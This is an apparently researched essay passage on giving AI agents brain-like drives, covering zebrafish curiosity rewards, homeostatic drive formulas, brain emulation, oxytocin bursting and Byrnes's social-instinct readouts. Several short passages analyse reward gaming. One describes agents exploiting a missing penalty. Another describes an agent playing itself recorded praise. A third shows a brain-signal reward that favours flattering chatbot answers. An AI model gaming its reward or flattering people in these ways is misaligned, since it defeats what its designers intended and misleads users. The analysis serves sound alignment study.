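Animals also explore when they need nothing in particular, and homeostatic reinforcement learning doesn't cover rewards from novelty. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) introduces an exploration drive called 3M-Progress and compares the resulting agents with real fish. The three Ms stand for model-memory mismatch.

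The target behaviour is a kind of giving up. A larval zebrafish that sees stripes drifting past will swim to hold its position. If experimenters stop its swimming from affecting the display, the fish struggles for a while, stops, and later tries again. Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that certain neurons signal each failed attempt. Astrocytes, which are non-neuronal brain cells, accumulate these signals and eventually trigger other cells that suppress swimming.

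Keller and colleagues simulated a swimmer with five joints and trained it in two stages. In the first, it swam freely to a target and then rested, while a network learned to predict what it would see after each movement. They froze this network, which then served as a memory of how swimming normally works. In the second stage they fixed the swimmer's head in place, so that swimming no longer changed the view, and a new network learned to make predictions under these conditions. If ε is the difference between the two networks' predictions and ε̂ is its running average, the reward is

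r = |ε̂ − ε|

minus a penalty for forceful movement. When the swimmer tries to swim, the memory predicts that the view will change and the new network learns that it won't, so ε should be large. When the swimmer rests, the two should mostly agree. Staying in either state lets the average catch up with the current value, which reduces the reward, so the agent does best by switching from time to time. Many other curiosity rewards fade as the agent learns its surroundings, but this one persists because the memory stays frozen.

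The main baselines were four existing curiosity drives, which reward an agent for surprising outcomes, unfamiliar sights, disagreement among several predictive networks, or improvement in its predictions. By 10 million training steps, agents with 3M-Progress alternated between swimming and resting, while agents with the other drives settled into constant activity or constant rest. The 3M-Progress agents' swimming also correlated best with that of 11 real fish around the moments when the fish stopped or started.

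The recordings covered about 300,000 cells, including about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes. For each cell, Keller and colleagues found the single artificial unit whose activity correlated with it most closely around the moments of giving up. They report that 3M-Progress agents captured nearly all the variance that a model could explain, and did much better than the four curiosity drives. The agents also outperformed a set of controls, including an agent rewarded only for saving energy, an untrained agent and a hand-built controller based on the circuit that Mu and colleagues proposed.

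Keller and colleagues did not train the agents on any fish data, which makes the match more impressive. But the match is easier to achieve than the number of cells suggests. Activity in different fish correlated almost perfectly around these moments, which suggests that much of the brain follows a few stereotyped patterns. A network that happens to contain those patterns can match the activity of most cells well, whatever those cells do.

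The alternation is also partly built in. Keller and colleagues took their requirements from zebrafish behaviour and chose the absolute value so that the agent would keep returning to both states. They note that the settings determine how often it switches.

For a hybrid, the frozen memory may be more useful than the score, because it shows how a programmer can write a drive without a bodily set point. In Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI*, Reece Keller describes such memories as fixed priors about the world and argues that animal intelligence rests on many of them. Here, the designers chose the training environment that produced the prior. If the swimmer had first learned in erratic currents, the same formula might have rewarded different behaviour, so the choice of early experience is effectively part of the drive.

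### Which drives a programmer can write

Thirst, salt appetite and temperature regulation are good candidates for writing by hand, because a programmer can look up the normal range, simulate how the body drifts away from it, and compare the result with an animal's behaviour. Yoshida and colleagues list versions of homeostatic reinforcement learning that handle camera images and continuous movement, and one that runs on a physical robot.

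These drives also have a natural stopping point, because overshooting reduces reward. A thirst drive gives an agent no reason to drink without limit, whereas a drive to increase a company's bank balance, which Byrnes expects some programmers to write, has no such stopping point. An agent that plans ahead might still hoard water to avoid future thirst.

Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards tied to a regulatory system and say that extending it to social rewards is a key challenge. Eleven years later, Yoshida and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a 2025 study in which Liu and colleagues identified hypothalamic circuits that seem to regulate an animal's social contact much as other circuits regulate food and water intake. If that is right, someone could write a passable social drive with recent social contact as h.

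Friendship would be much harder. If h only counts hours of contact, an hour with a stranger reduces the deficit as much as an hour with a friend, whereas a person who misses a friend wants that friend. Guilt fits the formula even less well. If a programmer defined guilt as a deficit that rises when the agent harms someone, and rewarded the agent for lowering it, the formula would reward the agent equally for making amends and for convincing itself that the victim deserved it.

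Compassion looks more promising at first. Yoshida and Man have explored agents that track one another's drives, which may lead them to help each other. In its simplest form, the combined drive might be

D(total) = D(self) + w·D(other)

where w is how much the other's needs count. With a large enough w, an agent would give its water to a thirstier companion. But it can't measure the companion's blood, so it has to estimate D(other) from what it sees. A companion who suffers quietly would then get no help, and the agent might lower its estimate simply by looking away. All three drives would also have to respond to learned ideas such as "friend" or "victim", for which no bodily sensor exists.

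### How a mistake in the formula becomes a goal

A quantity that the programmer leaves out of D has no effect on the reward. If D omits tissue damage in the thirst example, the first unit of water earns 0.76 whether the mouse reaches the spout across a cool floor or a hot plate. The mouse then has no reason to take a longer, cooler route, and as it learns, it will more reliably take the shorter one across the hot plate.

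A programmer can also omit half of the rule itself, for example by rewarding falls in thirst but forgetting to penalise rises. Under the full formula, an agent whose drive goes from 0 to 3 and back receives a penalty of 3 and then a reward worth slightly less than 3 after discounting. Without the penalty, every round trip gives a net reward, so the agent learns to run around in the heat and then drink, repeatedly. The same mistake in a compassion drive would reward an agent for making its companion thirsty and then bringing it water.

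The choice of units also affects the rewards, because the formula adds thirst to hunger without a set rate for converting one into the other. Suppose the programmer measures water in units half as large and the mouse stays the same. The thirst deficit becomes 8, hunger stays at 3, and the drive is √73. The same drink now removes two units and gives a reward of about 1.84, while the same bite of food gives about 0.30. The reward for the drink was about 1.4 times the reward for the food, and is now about six times as large.

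A bad proxy can shift the goal even when the rest of the formula works as intended. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus T to the reward for each portion of very tasty food. For a single need whose drive is the squared deviation, this is equivalent to raising the set point by T/2K, where K is the portion's nutritional effect, so the shift is larger for less nourishing food. If T is 4 and K is 1, the agent aims for two units above the healthy level. In their simulations, agents that started 50 units below the set point returned to it on ordinary food but settled above it on tasty food.

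Evolved drives have faults of this kind too. Yoshida and colleagues review work that models cocaine addiction with an extended version of the theory, and work that models the loss of pleasure in depression as a distortion of the drive function.

Social drives need proxies more than bodily drives do. Deokgun Park's *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) proposes a design close to a hybrid with hand-written drives. A learned predictor modelled on the cortex would work alongside programmed instincts, some of them in an "artificial hypothalamus". The predictor would start blank, whereas a hybrid's cortical model is trained on recordings. One of the instincts is a circuit that makes a positive tone of voice rewarding and a negative tone unpleasant, to help the agent learn from people. Park plans to raise the agent in a simulated home with a mother character whose behaviour researchers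 program by hand.

In that home, tone of voice might track approval closely, since the researchers control both. Elsewhere it would often mislead the agent, which would treat a parent's shouted warning about a hot stove as punishment and a flatterer as a friend. An agent that could play recordings might learn to play itself praise. Park proposes six experiments, the last of which tests whether the agent acquires language, but reports no results from them. None is designed to check whether the agent comes to value approval or only the sound of it.

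## Drive modules copied or inferred from the brain

A programmer who can't write a formula for friendship or guilt could try to take one from a brain that already has those drives. There are roughly three ways to do it, and thirst is a simple case for comparing them.

A bottom-up copy would simulate the cells of the thirst circuit and their connections. Its builders would expect the simulated animal to then get thirsty when it should. They would need a wiring diagram, measurements of how each kind of cell responds to its inputs, and a list of the chemicals that pass between the cells. If any of this were missing, the simulation might behave wrongly and leave them with little idea why.

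A functional copy would reproduce what each circuit does without simulating its cells. Its builders would need experiments showing, for example, that one group of cells drives drinking and another suppresses it, and under what conditions. They would then write a program that does the same. The copy would lack any function that nobody had identified.

Builders could also ignore the circuit and infer an animal's values by fitting a reward function to its choices or to recordings of its brain. The data would have to cover many states of the body, because an animal that always had water would provide little information about thirst.

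Both kinds of copy count as emulated modules if their parts affect one another as the real parts do, though a functional copy is much less detailed. A reward function inferred from data is only a simulation, because nothing in it has to correspond to a real circuit.

### Many rare cell types

The work involved in a copy depends partly on how many kinds of part it has. The hypothalamus and brainstem have a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, which atlases distinguish by the genes active in each neuron. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe how this variety grows with size. If N is the number of neurons in a region and T is the number of cell types, the relationship is roughly

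T = aNᵏ

In the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, k is below 1, so larger regions mostly contain more copies of the same cell types. In the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, k is above 1, so the number of cell types grows faster than the number of cells.

Chen and Macosko compare the deep regions to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules, where each rule needs its own code. One of their examples is swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order. The circuit also has to account for what is already in the mouth and stomach, and for breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. Chen and Macosko conclude that researchers will have to characterise thousands of specialised cell types, because an explanation of one circuit may not apply to another.

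Most of these types are also rare. Chen and Macosko point out that a disease could cause symptoms by killing 30% of a population of a few thousand neurons, and standard counting methods would not distinguish that loss from normal variation between people. An atlas built from sampled cells could include too few cells of a rare type to recognise it, and a bottom-up copy based on that atlas might then lack a drive.

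The cell counts come from several atlases, but Chen and Macosko's explanation for them is not independent support for Byrnes's theory, because they credit him with inspiring their division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

A module for human drives would need human data. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025) maps tissue from 11 donors. The atlas sorts 433,369 neurons and other cells into 452 clusters, according to *From identity to function*, a review by members of the same team. *HypoMap*, an atlas of the mouse hypothalamus, contains 384,925 cells. When the team compared human and mouse neurons from three parts of the hypothalamus, 33% of the clusters were specific to humans.

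The comparison relied on gene activity, so a human cell cluster may still have a function that a different cell type has in the mouse. Most experiments that stimulate or silence particular hypothalamic cells use rodents, so a functional copy based on those experiments could easily omit something that only the human circuit does.

### How the hypothalamus holds an emotional state

Even a complete list of cell types would not explain how the cells act together. Stimulating a group of neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus that carry an oestrogen receptor can make a male mouse attack its cagemates. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* recounts that this supported the idea that such cells are on switches for particular behaviours. But when David Anderson's group at the California Institute of Technology recorded these neurons, individual cells did not fire consistently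 during attacks. Only the combined activity of the population reflected the mouse's level of aggression.

Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*. The activity of the whole population can be pictured as a ball in a hilly landscape, where each location stands for a different combination of firing rates. A line attractor is a long, almost level gully. A ball pushed up the side rolls straight back to the floor, but a ball pushed along the floor drifts back only slowly. Its position along the gully can represent how aggressive the mouse is, and the slow drift lets the state outlast the intruder's visit.

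In the simplest mathematical version, a push of size 1 shrinks to e^(−t/τ) after t seconds, where τ is a time constant. If τ is 100 seconds along the gully and 2 seconds across it, then after 20 seconds 82% of a push along the gully remains, but almost none of a push across it. Three pushes of size 1 along the gully, 20 seconds apart, therefore add up, moving the ball to 1, then 1.82, then 2.49.

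Recordings alone can't establish that the hypothalamus produces this persistence, since another region might be supplying it. Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested this by stimulating the cells directly, in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. The mice couldn't fight because the microscope required their heads to be held still. Many of the same neurons respond when a mouse watches other mice fight, so the team recorded mice that were watching a fight. They then fitted a model to each mouse's neural activity and used it to identify two groups of neurons. One group contributed most to the population's position along the gully, and the other to its movement across the gully.

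They then took the fighting mice away and used light to stimulate five neurons at a time, in two-second pulses 20 seconds apart. When the five neurons came from the group that tracked position along the gully, activity rose across that group and was still above its starting level when the next pulse arrived. Activity built up over successive pulses but levelled off after the third, so a copy would need an upper limit that the simple formula lacks. When the five came from the other group, activity jumped and then returned to its starting level.

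Vinograd and colleagues also moved the activity along the gully and then pushed it sideways. It returned to its new position along the gully, whereas a landscape with a single pit would have brought it back to the original one. Stimulating neurons outside both groups did not move the activity in either direction.

This is strong evidence that the hypothalamus can hold a state for a minute or more by itself. The evidence that the state is anger is weaker, because the stimulated mice did not visibly change their behaviour. Anderson also told The Transmitter that nobody yet knows which other neurons use the signal, or how. Researchers would need that information to build a module that sends the right state signal to the cortex.

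*The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus* (Nair, Vinograd and colleagues, 2025) proposes that approximate line attractors may encode the intensity and duration of affective internal states more generally. The main experiments so far cover aggression in male mice and sexual arousal in females, and all come from Anderson's group.

A functional copy of a line attractor could be as simple as a single variable that adds up its inputs and decays slowly, which would reproduce most of these results. A bottom-up copy would have to get the slow decay from the cells, and ordinary fast synapses don't seem to provide it. Vinograd and colleagues simulated networks with the density of connections they had estimated from the mice, where stimulating one neuron clearly affected about 36% of the others in its group. Activity faded too quickly in networks that used only fast signalling.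 To match the mice, each connection's effect had to last about 20 seconds, which suggests slow chemical messengers. In a separate study, the same researchers disabled the neurons' ability to detect two such messengers, oxytocin and vasopressin, and the line attractor failed to form.

The body's state also changes the attractor. The female version requires oestrogen and progesterone, so it forms only during part of the reproductive cycle. According to a preprint described by The Transmitter, neural activity in hungry males enters the aggression attractor sooner than in sated males and moves back down it more slowly. It also reports that starvation eliminates the attractor. Until recently, a programmer who wrote separate variables for hunger and aggression would have missed this interaction.

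### Thirty years to explain a pulse of oxytocin

Oxytocin also controls the release of milk, which rat pups get intermittently as they suckle. The mother's oxytocin cells normally fire one to three times a second, independently of one another. About every five minutes during suckling, they all fire together, each 50 to 150 times within one to three seconds. This sends a pulse of oxytocin into the blood, and about ten seconds later, according to the review *Beyond lactation*, the pressure in the mammary gland rises.

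Wakerley and Lincoln recorded these bursts in anaesthetised rats in the 1970s. Researchers struggled to explain how the cells could fire together, since neither synapses nor electrical junctions linked them. Each cell's bursts were much alike, so researchers suspected a mechanism inside the cell, but they couldn't find one. Hypothalamic tissue kept alive in a dish did not burst in the same way.

The explanation depends on dendrites, the branches that neurons normally use to receive signals. Oxytocin cells also release oxytocin from their dendrites, which hold about 95% of the oxytocin in the supraoptic nuclei, where many of these cells are. Gareth Leng, a physiologist whose group did much of the work, recalls that early experiments on oxytocin's effects in the brain only defined the questions, and answering them took another twenty years.

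Leng was one of the researchers behind the model that finally produced the bursts. Rossoni, Feng and colleagues (2008), in *Emergent Synchronous Bursting of Oxytocin Neuronal Network*, simulated 48 neurons whose dendrites lie side by side in 12 bundles. Each neuron has two dendrites, in different bundles, and fires when random input pushes its voltage over a threshold. Its own recent firing raises the threshold, and oxytocin from neighbouring dendrites lowers it. The amount of oxytocin that a dendrite has ready for release, S, changes as follows:

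dS/dt = k − S/τ − release

Suckling adds to the store at rate k. The store declines by itself with a time constant τ of 400 seconds, and each release partly depletes it. A cell releases oxytocin from its dendrites only when spikes come less than 50 milliseconds apart, which is rare between bursts.

During suckling, the stores therefore grow for several minutes. Eventually a few neighbouring cells happen to fire rapidly at the same time and release enough oxytocin to make other cells in their bundles fire. Those cells release more, and because each neuron belongs to two bundles, the burst spreads through the whole network. The burst depletes the stores and makes the cells produce endocannabinoids, chemicals that weaken their inputs and keep them quiet for up to 20 seconds. Without suckling, k is zero and no bursts occur.

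The simulated bursts came every 248 seconds on average and contained 50 to 70 spikes, much as in rats. Rossoni and colleagues had tuned the model to match the shape of real bursts and the timing of spikes, so some agreement is unsurprising. The model's response to changes in its input is more convincing. Extra excitation stopped the bursts, and extra inhibition could start them when suckling was too weak to do so. The same happens in rats, where concentrated salt solution excites the oxytocin cells but blocks their bursts, and GABA, an inhibitory transmitter, can trigger one. The reason may be that, as in the model, extra firing between bursts uses up the oxytocin before enough of it accumulates.

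The model gives each cell independent random input, but Popescu, Buraei and colleagues found that inhibitory input to these cells arrives in bursts, which become more common during lactation (*Lactation induces increased IPSC bursting in oxytocinergic neurons*, 2019).

### What a brain scan leaves out

The oxytocin cells in the supraoptic nuclei don't use synapses to coordinate, so a scan that recorded every synapse there would not reveal how they do it. It might show the dendrites lying side by side, but not how suckling changes the amount of oxytocin they can release.

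Zanichelli and colleagues describe the same problem for brain emulation in general in the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Electron microscopy, the source of nearly all wiring diagrams at this resolution, reveals little about which transmitters a neuron uses, which receptors it carries or which ion channels it has. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it preserves labels attached to particular proteins. It could fill in some of the missing chemistry, but it still requires dead tissue, so it can't track how chemical levels change as an animal gets hungry or frightened.

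Recordings of electrical activity in living animals don't make up for the missing chemical data. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different settings of a model can often fit the same passive recordings, and recommend experiments that stimulate chosen neurons and measure the effect on others. Vinograd and colleagues did this for one small group of cells. The largest dense wiring diagram from a mouse covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which contains none of the circuits that a drive module would copy.

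Zanichelli and colleagues require even a minimal brain emulation to have several neuromodulatory systems that interact and feed back on one another. On their scale, a model with dopamine alone ranks only one step above the many models with no neuromodulation.

Results from the fruit fly make the bottom-up approach look more feasible. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of the adult fly's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on them have successfully predicted neural responses and the functions of circuits for feeding and grooming. But a model that leaves out neuromodulation might identify the cells that make a fly eat and still not explain why a hungry fly eats more.

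### Whether function is easier to copy than cells

In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes uses the oxytocin case to argue for functional copies. He says that anyone who wants the high-level behaviour can, to a first approximation, simply specify that these cells release a short pulse of oxytocin every few minutes during suckling. Researchers needed decades to derive the same behaviour from the properties of the neurons, even though the cells were unusually easy to reach and the researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain. Someone simulating an unfamiliar circuit would not know what it was supposed to do, so could not tell whether the simulation was finished.

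His other examples suggest that the oxytocin cells are not a freak case:

- If a rat feels sick a few hours after trying a new food, it learns to avoid that food. Some cells in its cortex undergo chemical changes that start 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last for up to eight hours, so a laboratory that measured how the cells respond over a few seconds would miss them.
- Many receptors do more than let electric current into a cell. They set off chains of reactions that can alter almost anything about it, including how it learns and which genes are active, over almost any period.
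- The circuit that drives a lobster's stomach has about thirty neurons and a known wiring diagram, yet decades of modelling have not fully explained how it works. Byrnes takes this one from a popular book and says he hasn't checked it.

Byrnes suspects that the number of kinds of component in the brain is closer to the number of circuits than people who favour the bottom-up route may assume. They may expect a few kinds of component arranged in an enormous number of circuits, which would make the components quicker to study. Odd components keep turning up, and Byrnes puts the number of distinct functions at no more than hundreds or the low thousands, because about 20,000 protein-coding genes have to specify the brain along with the rest of the body. The gene count is a loose guide, since genes can act in many combinations. If Chen and Macosko are right that many cell types do one specialised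 job each, a functional copy would save work mainly because each job is easier to describe than the cells that do it.

Byrnes would rather be wrong, because a copy that nobody understood would be harder to modify for dangerous purposes than a published algorithm.

The weakness of his argument is that his one-line rule for oxytocin fails on an experiment it was not written for. Injecting rats with concentrated salt solution blocks the bursts, but under the rule they would continue. Salt also makes animals thirsty, so a module with separate rules for thirst and nursing might miss a connection between them. The rule also leaves out the number of pups, which strongly influences the bursts, according to *The interplay between glutamatergic circuits and oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus*. Its only output is the pulse into the blood, though the dendrites also release oxytocin inside the brain,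 where it may affect other drives.

A programmer could fix the salt problem by adding Rossoni and colleagues' store. If ordinary firing drains a fraction c of the store each second, the store settles at

S = k / (1/τ + c)

With k at 0.5, τ at 400 seconds and c at 0.0025, S settles at 100. If salt triples c, S settles at 50. If a burst needs 80, the salt will prevent it. (The values of c and the 80 are only for illustration.)

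This repair takes one equation instead of 48 simulated neurons, which supports Byrnes's claim that functions are easier to copy once someone has identified them. But the idea of a store came from slow research on cells, which his one-line rule had seemed to make unnecessary. Rossoni and colleagues' model also reproduced the effects of salt and GABA without being tuned to match them. Unlike a functional copy, an accurate bottom-up copy can include functions that its builders never noticed.

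Few builders will care if an AI gets milk release wrong, but the same gap would matter far more in a social drive, where nobody has a full list of what the circuits do. For example, an undiscovered interaction might make a frightened parent less likely to attack its young. A functional copy of fear and aggression would lack that interaction, and the builders would have no reason to look for it. Functional copying therefore looks most dependable for thirst and hunger, which programmers can already write fairly well by hand.

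In a comment on Byrnes's post, a reader named Cannell proposes a way to avoid listing the functions. Researchers would fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, build a detailed simulation of the enclosure and the mouse's body, and train a network to control the simulated body until the simulated mouse behaved like the real one. The network might then learn functions that nobody had named. But it could learn them only from situations that occurred in the recordings, so the data would have to include nursing, hunger and fear, preferably in combination.

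### Inferring values from people's brains

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, would use brain recordings to infer what people value. His proposal is for general-purpose AI models such as chatbots, which developers commonly train on people's ratings of their answers. Donoso would also record the rater's brain activity while they judge an answer, and train the model to maximise the average of

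r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is a request, y is the model's answer and r is the rating a person is expected to give it. B is a number taken from brain activity related to valuation, and α is its weight. The last term penalizes the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, by comparing the probability π that the model gives y with the probability π_ref that the earlier version gives y. Since nobody can record a person's reaction to every possible answer, a second network could learn to predict B from existing recordings.

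Donoso hopes B would capture things a rating leaves out, such as how confident the person was or how much effort the judgement took. He also thinks the signal is somewhat objective because some of the brain's valuation is automatic. But an automatic reaction can conflict with a considered one. Suppose a blunt answer gets a rating of 0.7 and a brain signal of 0.1, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.5. Leaving out the last term, the blunt answer scores higher if α is 0.1 (0.71 to 0.65), and the flattering one scores higher if α is 0.5 (0.85 to 0.75). The recordings don't determine α, so the developers would have to choose how much weight to give an automatic reaction relative to a considered judgement.

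The available recording methods also make it hard to measure the drives. EEG, which uses scalp electrodes, is cheap and fast but mostly detects activity in the cortex. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, covers the whole brain but is slow and requires lying still in a scanner. The main valuation regions that Donoso proposes to record are the ventral striatum, two areas at the front of the cortex, the insula and the amygdala. He doesn't include the hypothalamus. In Byrnes's division, the regions on Donoso's list all belong to the learning part of the brain, so their signals would mostly reflect what a person has learned to value rather than the drives that guided the learning.

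A single reaction is also ambiguous. A strong response to a glass of water might mean that the person is thirsty, likes this kind of water, or is glad the scan is nearly over. Researchers would have to record the same person at different levels of thirst to separate these possibilities, but for guilt or attachment they may not know what to vary.

Donoso acknowledges that brain data are noisy and differ between people, and that inferring a mental process from activity in a region isn't straightforward. His paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method. He works for a neurotechnology company. He cites a 2026 study in which Zhang and colleagues used EEG signals to bring an image-generation model's outputs closer to people's preferences. That result is encouraging for the general idea, but a preference between pictures is very different from a drive.

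Even if the method works, it would give a hybrid only an estimate of reward. A drive module also has to track how a need changes over time and send a state signal to the cortex, and B does neither. B might be more useful as an addition to a hand-written module. Keramati and Gutkin's formula doesn't set a rate for trading thirst against hunger. Donoso cites imaging studies suggesting that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex values different kinds of goods on a common scale. Recordings of people choosing between food and water, at several levels of hunger and thirst, might therefore help a programmer set that rate.

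## From cortex to drives: how a fixed module can respond to learned ideas

The body has no sensor for friendship or shame, so a social drive module has to respond to what the cortex has learned about other people. In an example from Asterisk, someone makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire and feels ashamed. On Byrnes's theory, much of the shame comes from a negative reward that the steering subsystem generates. But the hypothalamus and brainstem have no concept of a scientist, and evolution could not have specified which cells in this person's cortex would come to represent one.

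*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint by Byrnes, raises the same question about an insult. The question is a version of what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's internal symbols get connected to what they stand for. Byrnes pictures the cortex's knowledge as a huge list of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A cortical predictor would give a drive module a similar list. One of the patterns might mean "she just insulted me", but nothing in the network would label it that way.

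A builder can't wire the module to the right pattern without knowing which pattern it is. A learning algorithm could find it, but only with a signal that marks insults as they happen, and producing that signal seems to require a module that already recognises insults. Byrnes's solution is to start with a very crude signal.

### From a crude detector to a learned idea

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* uses fear of spiders to explain the basic mechanism. The superior colliculus, a visual structure in the brainstem, works separately from the visual cortex and detects simple patterns of shape and movement. When something skitters across a person's view, the brainstem makes them jittery and turns their eyes towards it. This innate detector makes mistakes, so a centipede can set it off and an odd-looking spider that keeps still may not.

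Meanwhile, a readout receives a broad sample of cortical activity and learns to predict the brainstem's reaction a fraction of a second ahead. The cortex's pattern for "spider" is active on many of these occasions, so the readout comes to respond to it. Byrnes calls such a readout a short-term predictor, and calls those that signal to the steering subsystem what a thought implies Thought Assessors. He thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, each predicting a different reaction.

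The brainstem can then react to the prediction, so it can respond to a sentence without processing language. If someone says "there's a spider behind you", no detector fires, but the words activate the cortical pattern, the readout's output rises, and the person gets jittery.

Asterisk describes how the same process might work for laughter. The hypothalamus would make a baby laugh when it detects slight danger alongside strong signs of safety, as in tickling or peekaboo. A readout would learn to predict this reaction from cortical activity and gradually extend the reaction to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, including jokes.

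The evidence for this mechanism is suggestive. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. We would expect something like this if a brain trained many separate readouts. Songbirds provide better evidence that rewards can depend on learned content. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. Evolution can't have wired these neurons to a particular older bird's song, so the young bird's brain must connect them to something it has learned. But the finding doesn't establish that a readout like Byrnes's makes the connection.

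### How a readout assigns credit

Byrnes doesn't commit to a formula for the readout. One of the simplest that would do the job is the delta rule:

w ← w + α(s − w·x)x

Here x is a list of cortical features, w is the readout's weight for each feature, and w·x is the readout's prediction. s is the reaction that occurred, and α is the learning rate. The rule raises the weights of active features when the prediction is too low and lowers them when it is too high.

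Suppose a small child sees her grandmother only in her grandmother's kitchen and gets a hug at every visit. The hug sets off an innate comfort reaction, so s = 1. The first cortical feature represents the grandmother and the second represents the kitchen. Both are always active together, so x = (1, 1). With α at 0.25 and both weights starting at 0, each weight rises to 0.25 after the first visit and 0.375 after the second, and eventually settles at 0.5. The readout then predicts s exactly, but half of the prediction comes from the kitchen feature.

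One day the child finds the kitchen empty, so x = (0, 1) and s = 0. The readout predicts 0.5, so the error is −0.5 and the kitchen's weight falls to 0.375. More visits to an empty kitchen would move it towards 0, while the grandmother's weight would stay at 0.5. If the child also keeps getting hugs in the kitchen on other visits, the grandmother's weight gradually rises to 1 and the kitchen's falls to 0.

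The split also depends on how strongly each feature fires. If the grandmother feature had a value of 2 at every visit and the kitchen feature had a value of 1, the weights would settle at 0.4 and 0.2. The grandmother would account for 0.8 of the prediction, only because her feature was stronger.

A similar problem arises when a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift. The active features then include those representing Swift, so the readout would learn to predict fear from them. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which changes x, and by keeping α at or near zero unless the person is attending to what they see. He suspects that acetylcholine is involved but says he doesn't know the details.

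### Reading another person's feelings

Compassion also requires the drive module to receive a signal about what someone else feels. Byrnes proposes that the brain has at least two readouts for physiological arousal, the state of alertness that comes with stress or excitement. One takes visual patterns as input. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, this readout learns to predict her employee's stress from the sight of her.

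The second readout takes its input from the cortex's model of bodily feelings, and it learns only while the employee is attending to his own body. It learns the almost trivial fact that the feeling of stress goes with actual stress. But Byrnes suggests that when a face or voice detector fires, the brain briefly stops attending to its own body. The cortex's model of feelings can then settle on whatever fits Zoe. If she seems stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active for a fraction of a second and the second readout responds. Since the detector has just fired, the brainstem can treat this response as information about Zoe.

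Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation, though he admits the name may overstate what happens, since the cortex might only be associating Zoe with stress. It works only for feelings. If the employee imagines Zoe looking at a saxophone, the brainstem can't use the information, because it doesn't represent saxophones.

A fixed circuit could turn these signals into a reward. In simplified form, Byrnes's proposal is

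r = f · a · p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how important the encounter feels. Suppose a boss and a neighbour are both on good terms with someone, with f at 0.8, and both look equally displeased, with p at −0.5. If a is 1 for the boss and 0.25 for the neighbour, the boss's displeasure gives a reward of −0.4 and the neighbour's gives −0.1. An enemy's displeasure gives a positive reward, which is how Byrnes explains spite.

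The same circuit could make an insult hurt. Byrnes thinks people have an innate detector for eye contact, and someone who makes eye contact is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. If the circuit is most active at such moments, it will mostly reward being liked and punish being disliked. Byrnes uses this to explain why some people seem to care more about being admired than about others' happiness. They may react strongly to eye contact but only weakly to a person at the edge of their view. If he is right, a designer could change what an agent comes to care about by adjusting the sensitivity of a face detector.

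Most of this is hypothesis, and Byrnes says he becomes less confident as his argument proceeds. He considers the innate detectors and short-term predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the empathetic simulations, and describes the social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where the friend-or-enemy neurons are. He cites a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues in which rats freed a trapped rat only if they were on friendly terms with it. The result fits a compassion circuit, but he points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

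### Attaching readouts to a finished cortex

In an animal, the readouts learn alongside the cortex for years. A hybrid's cortical model would already be trained, but no readouts would connect it to the new drive module. The builder would have to check that the cortical model contains the relevant ideas, then train the readouts. A model of a mouse's visual cortex has no pattern for an insult, so no readout could detect one. Byrnes's proposed mechanism for compassion also requires a cortical model of the body's own feelings and a way to disconnect it briefly from the body. The predictors that Wang, Willeke and their colleagues trained have neither.

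The readouts would not transfer easily between models. Mouse models built on Wang and colleagues' frozen core share its 512 features, but a core trained from scratch would probably have different features, and weights fitted to the old ones would be meaningless for the new core. A readout that used individual neurons would have the same problem with every new animal.

Training can use fresh experience or labelled examples. With fresh experience, the hybrid would live in a simulated body, innate detectors would trigger reactions, and the delta rule would use those reactions to train the link from cortex to drives. The builder would have to supply the detectors, which might be easy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that adequate software for detecting human speech surely exists already. But the choice of detectors helps determine whom the agent cares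 about. The agent may be indifferent to people the detectors miss, and if the detectors respond to teddy bears, it may spend resources on the bears' welfare. The innate detectors in humans seem to respond to appealing animals too. Byrnes is inclined to tune an AGI's detectors to people alone, reasoning that people would then make sure animals were treated well.

Labelled examples would avoid the need for a simulated life, but a readout with hundreds of weights needs many of them. Suppose a laboratory labels 100 moments of cortical activity as friendly or unfriendly, then fits a readout with one weight for each of 512 features. There would be at least 412 independent ways to change the weights without altering any of the 100 predictions, and these changes could make a large difference in a situation the laboratory hadn't recorded. The delta rule would settle on one set of weights, as it did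 with the kitchen, but the laboratory couldn't tell from the data whether it was the right one.

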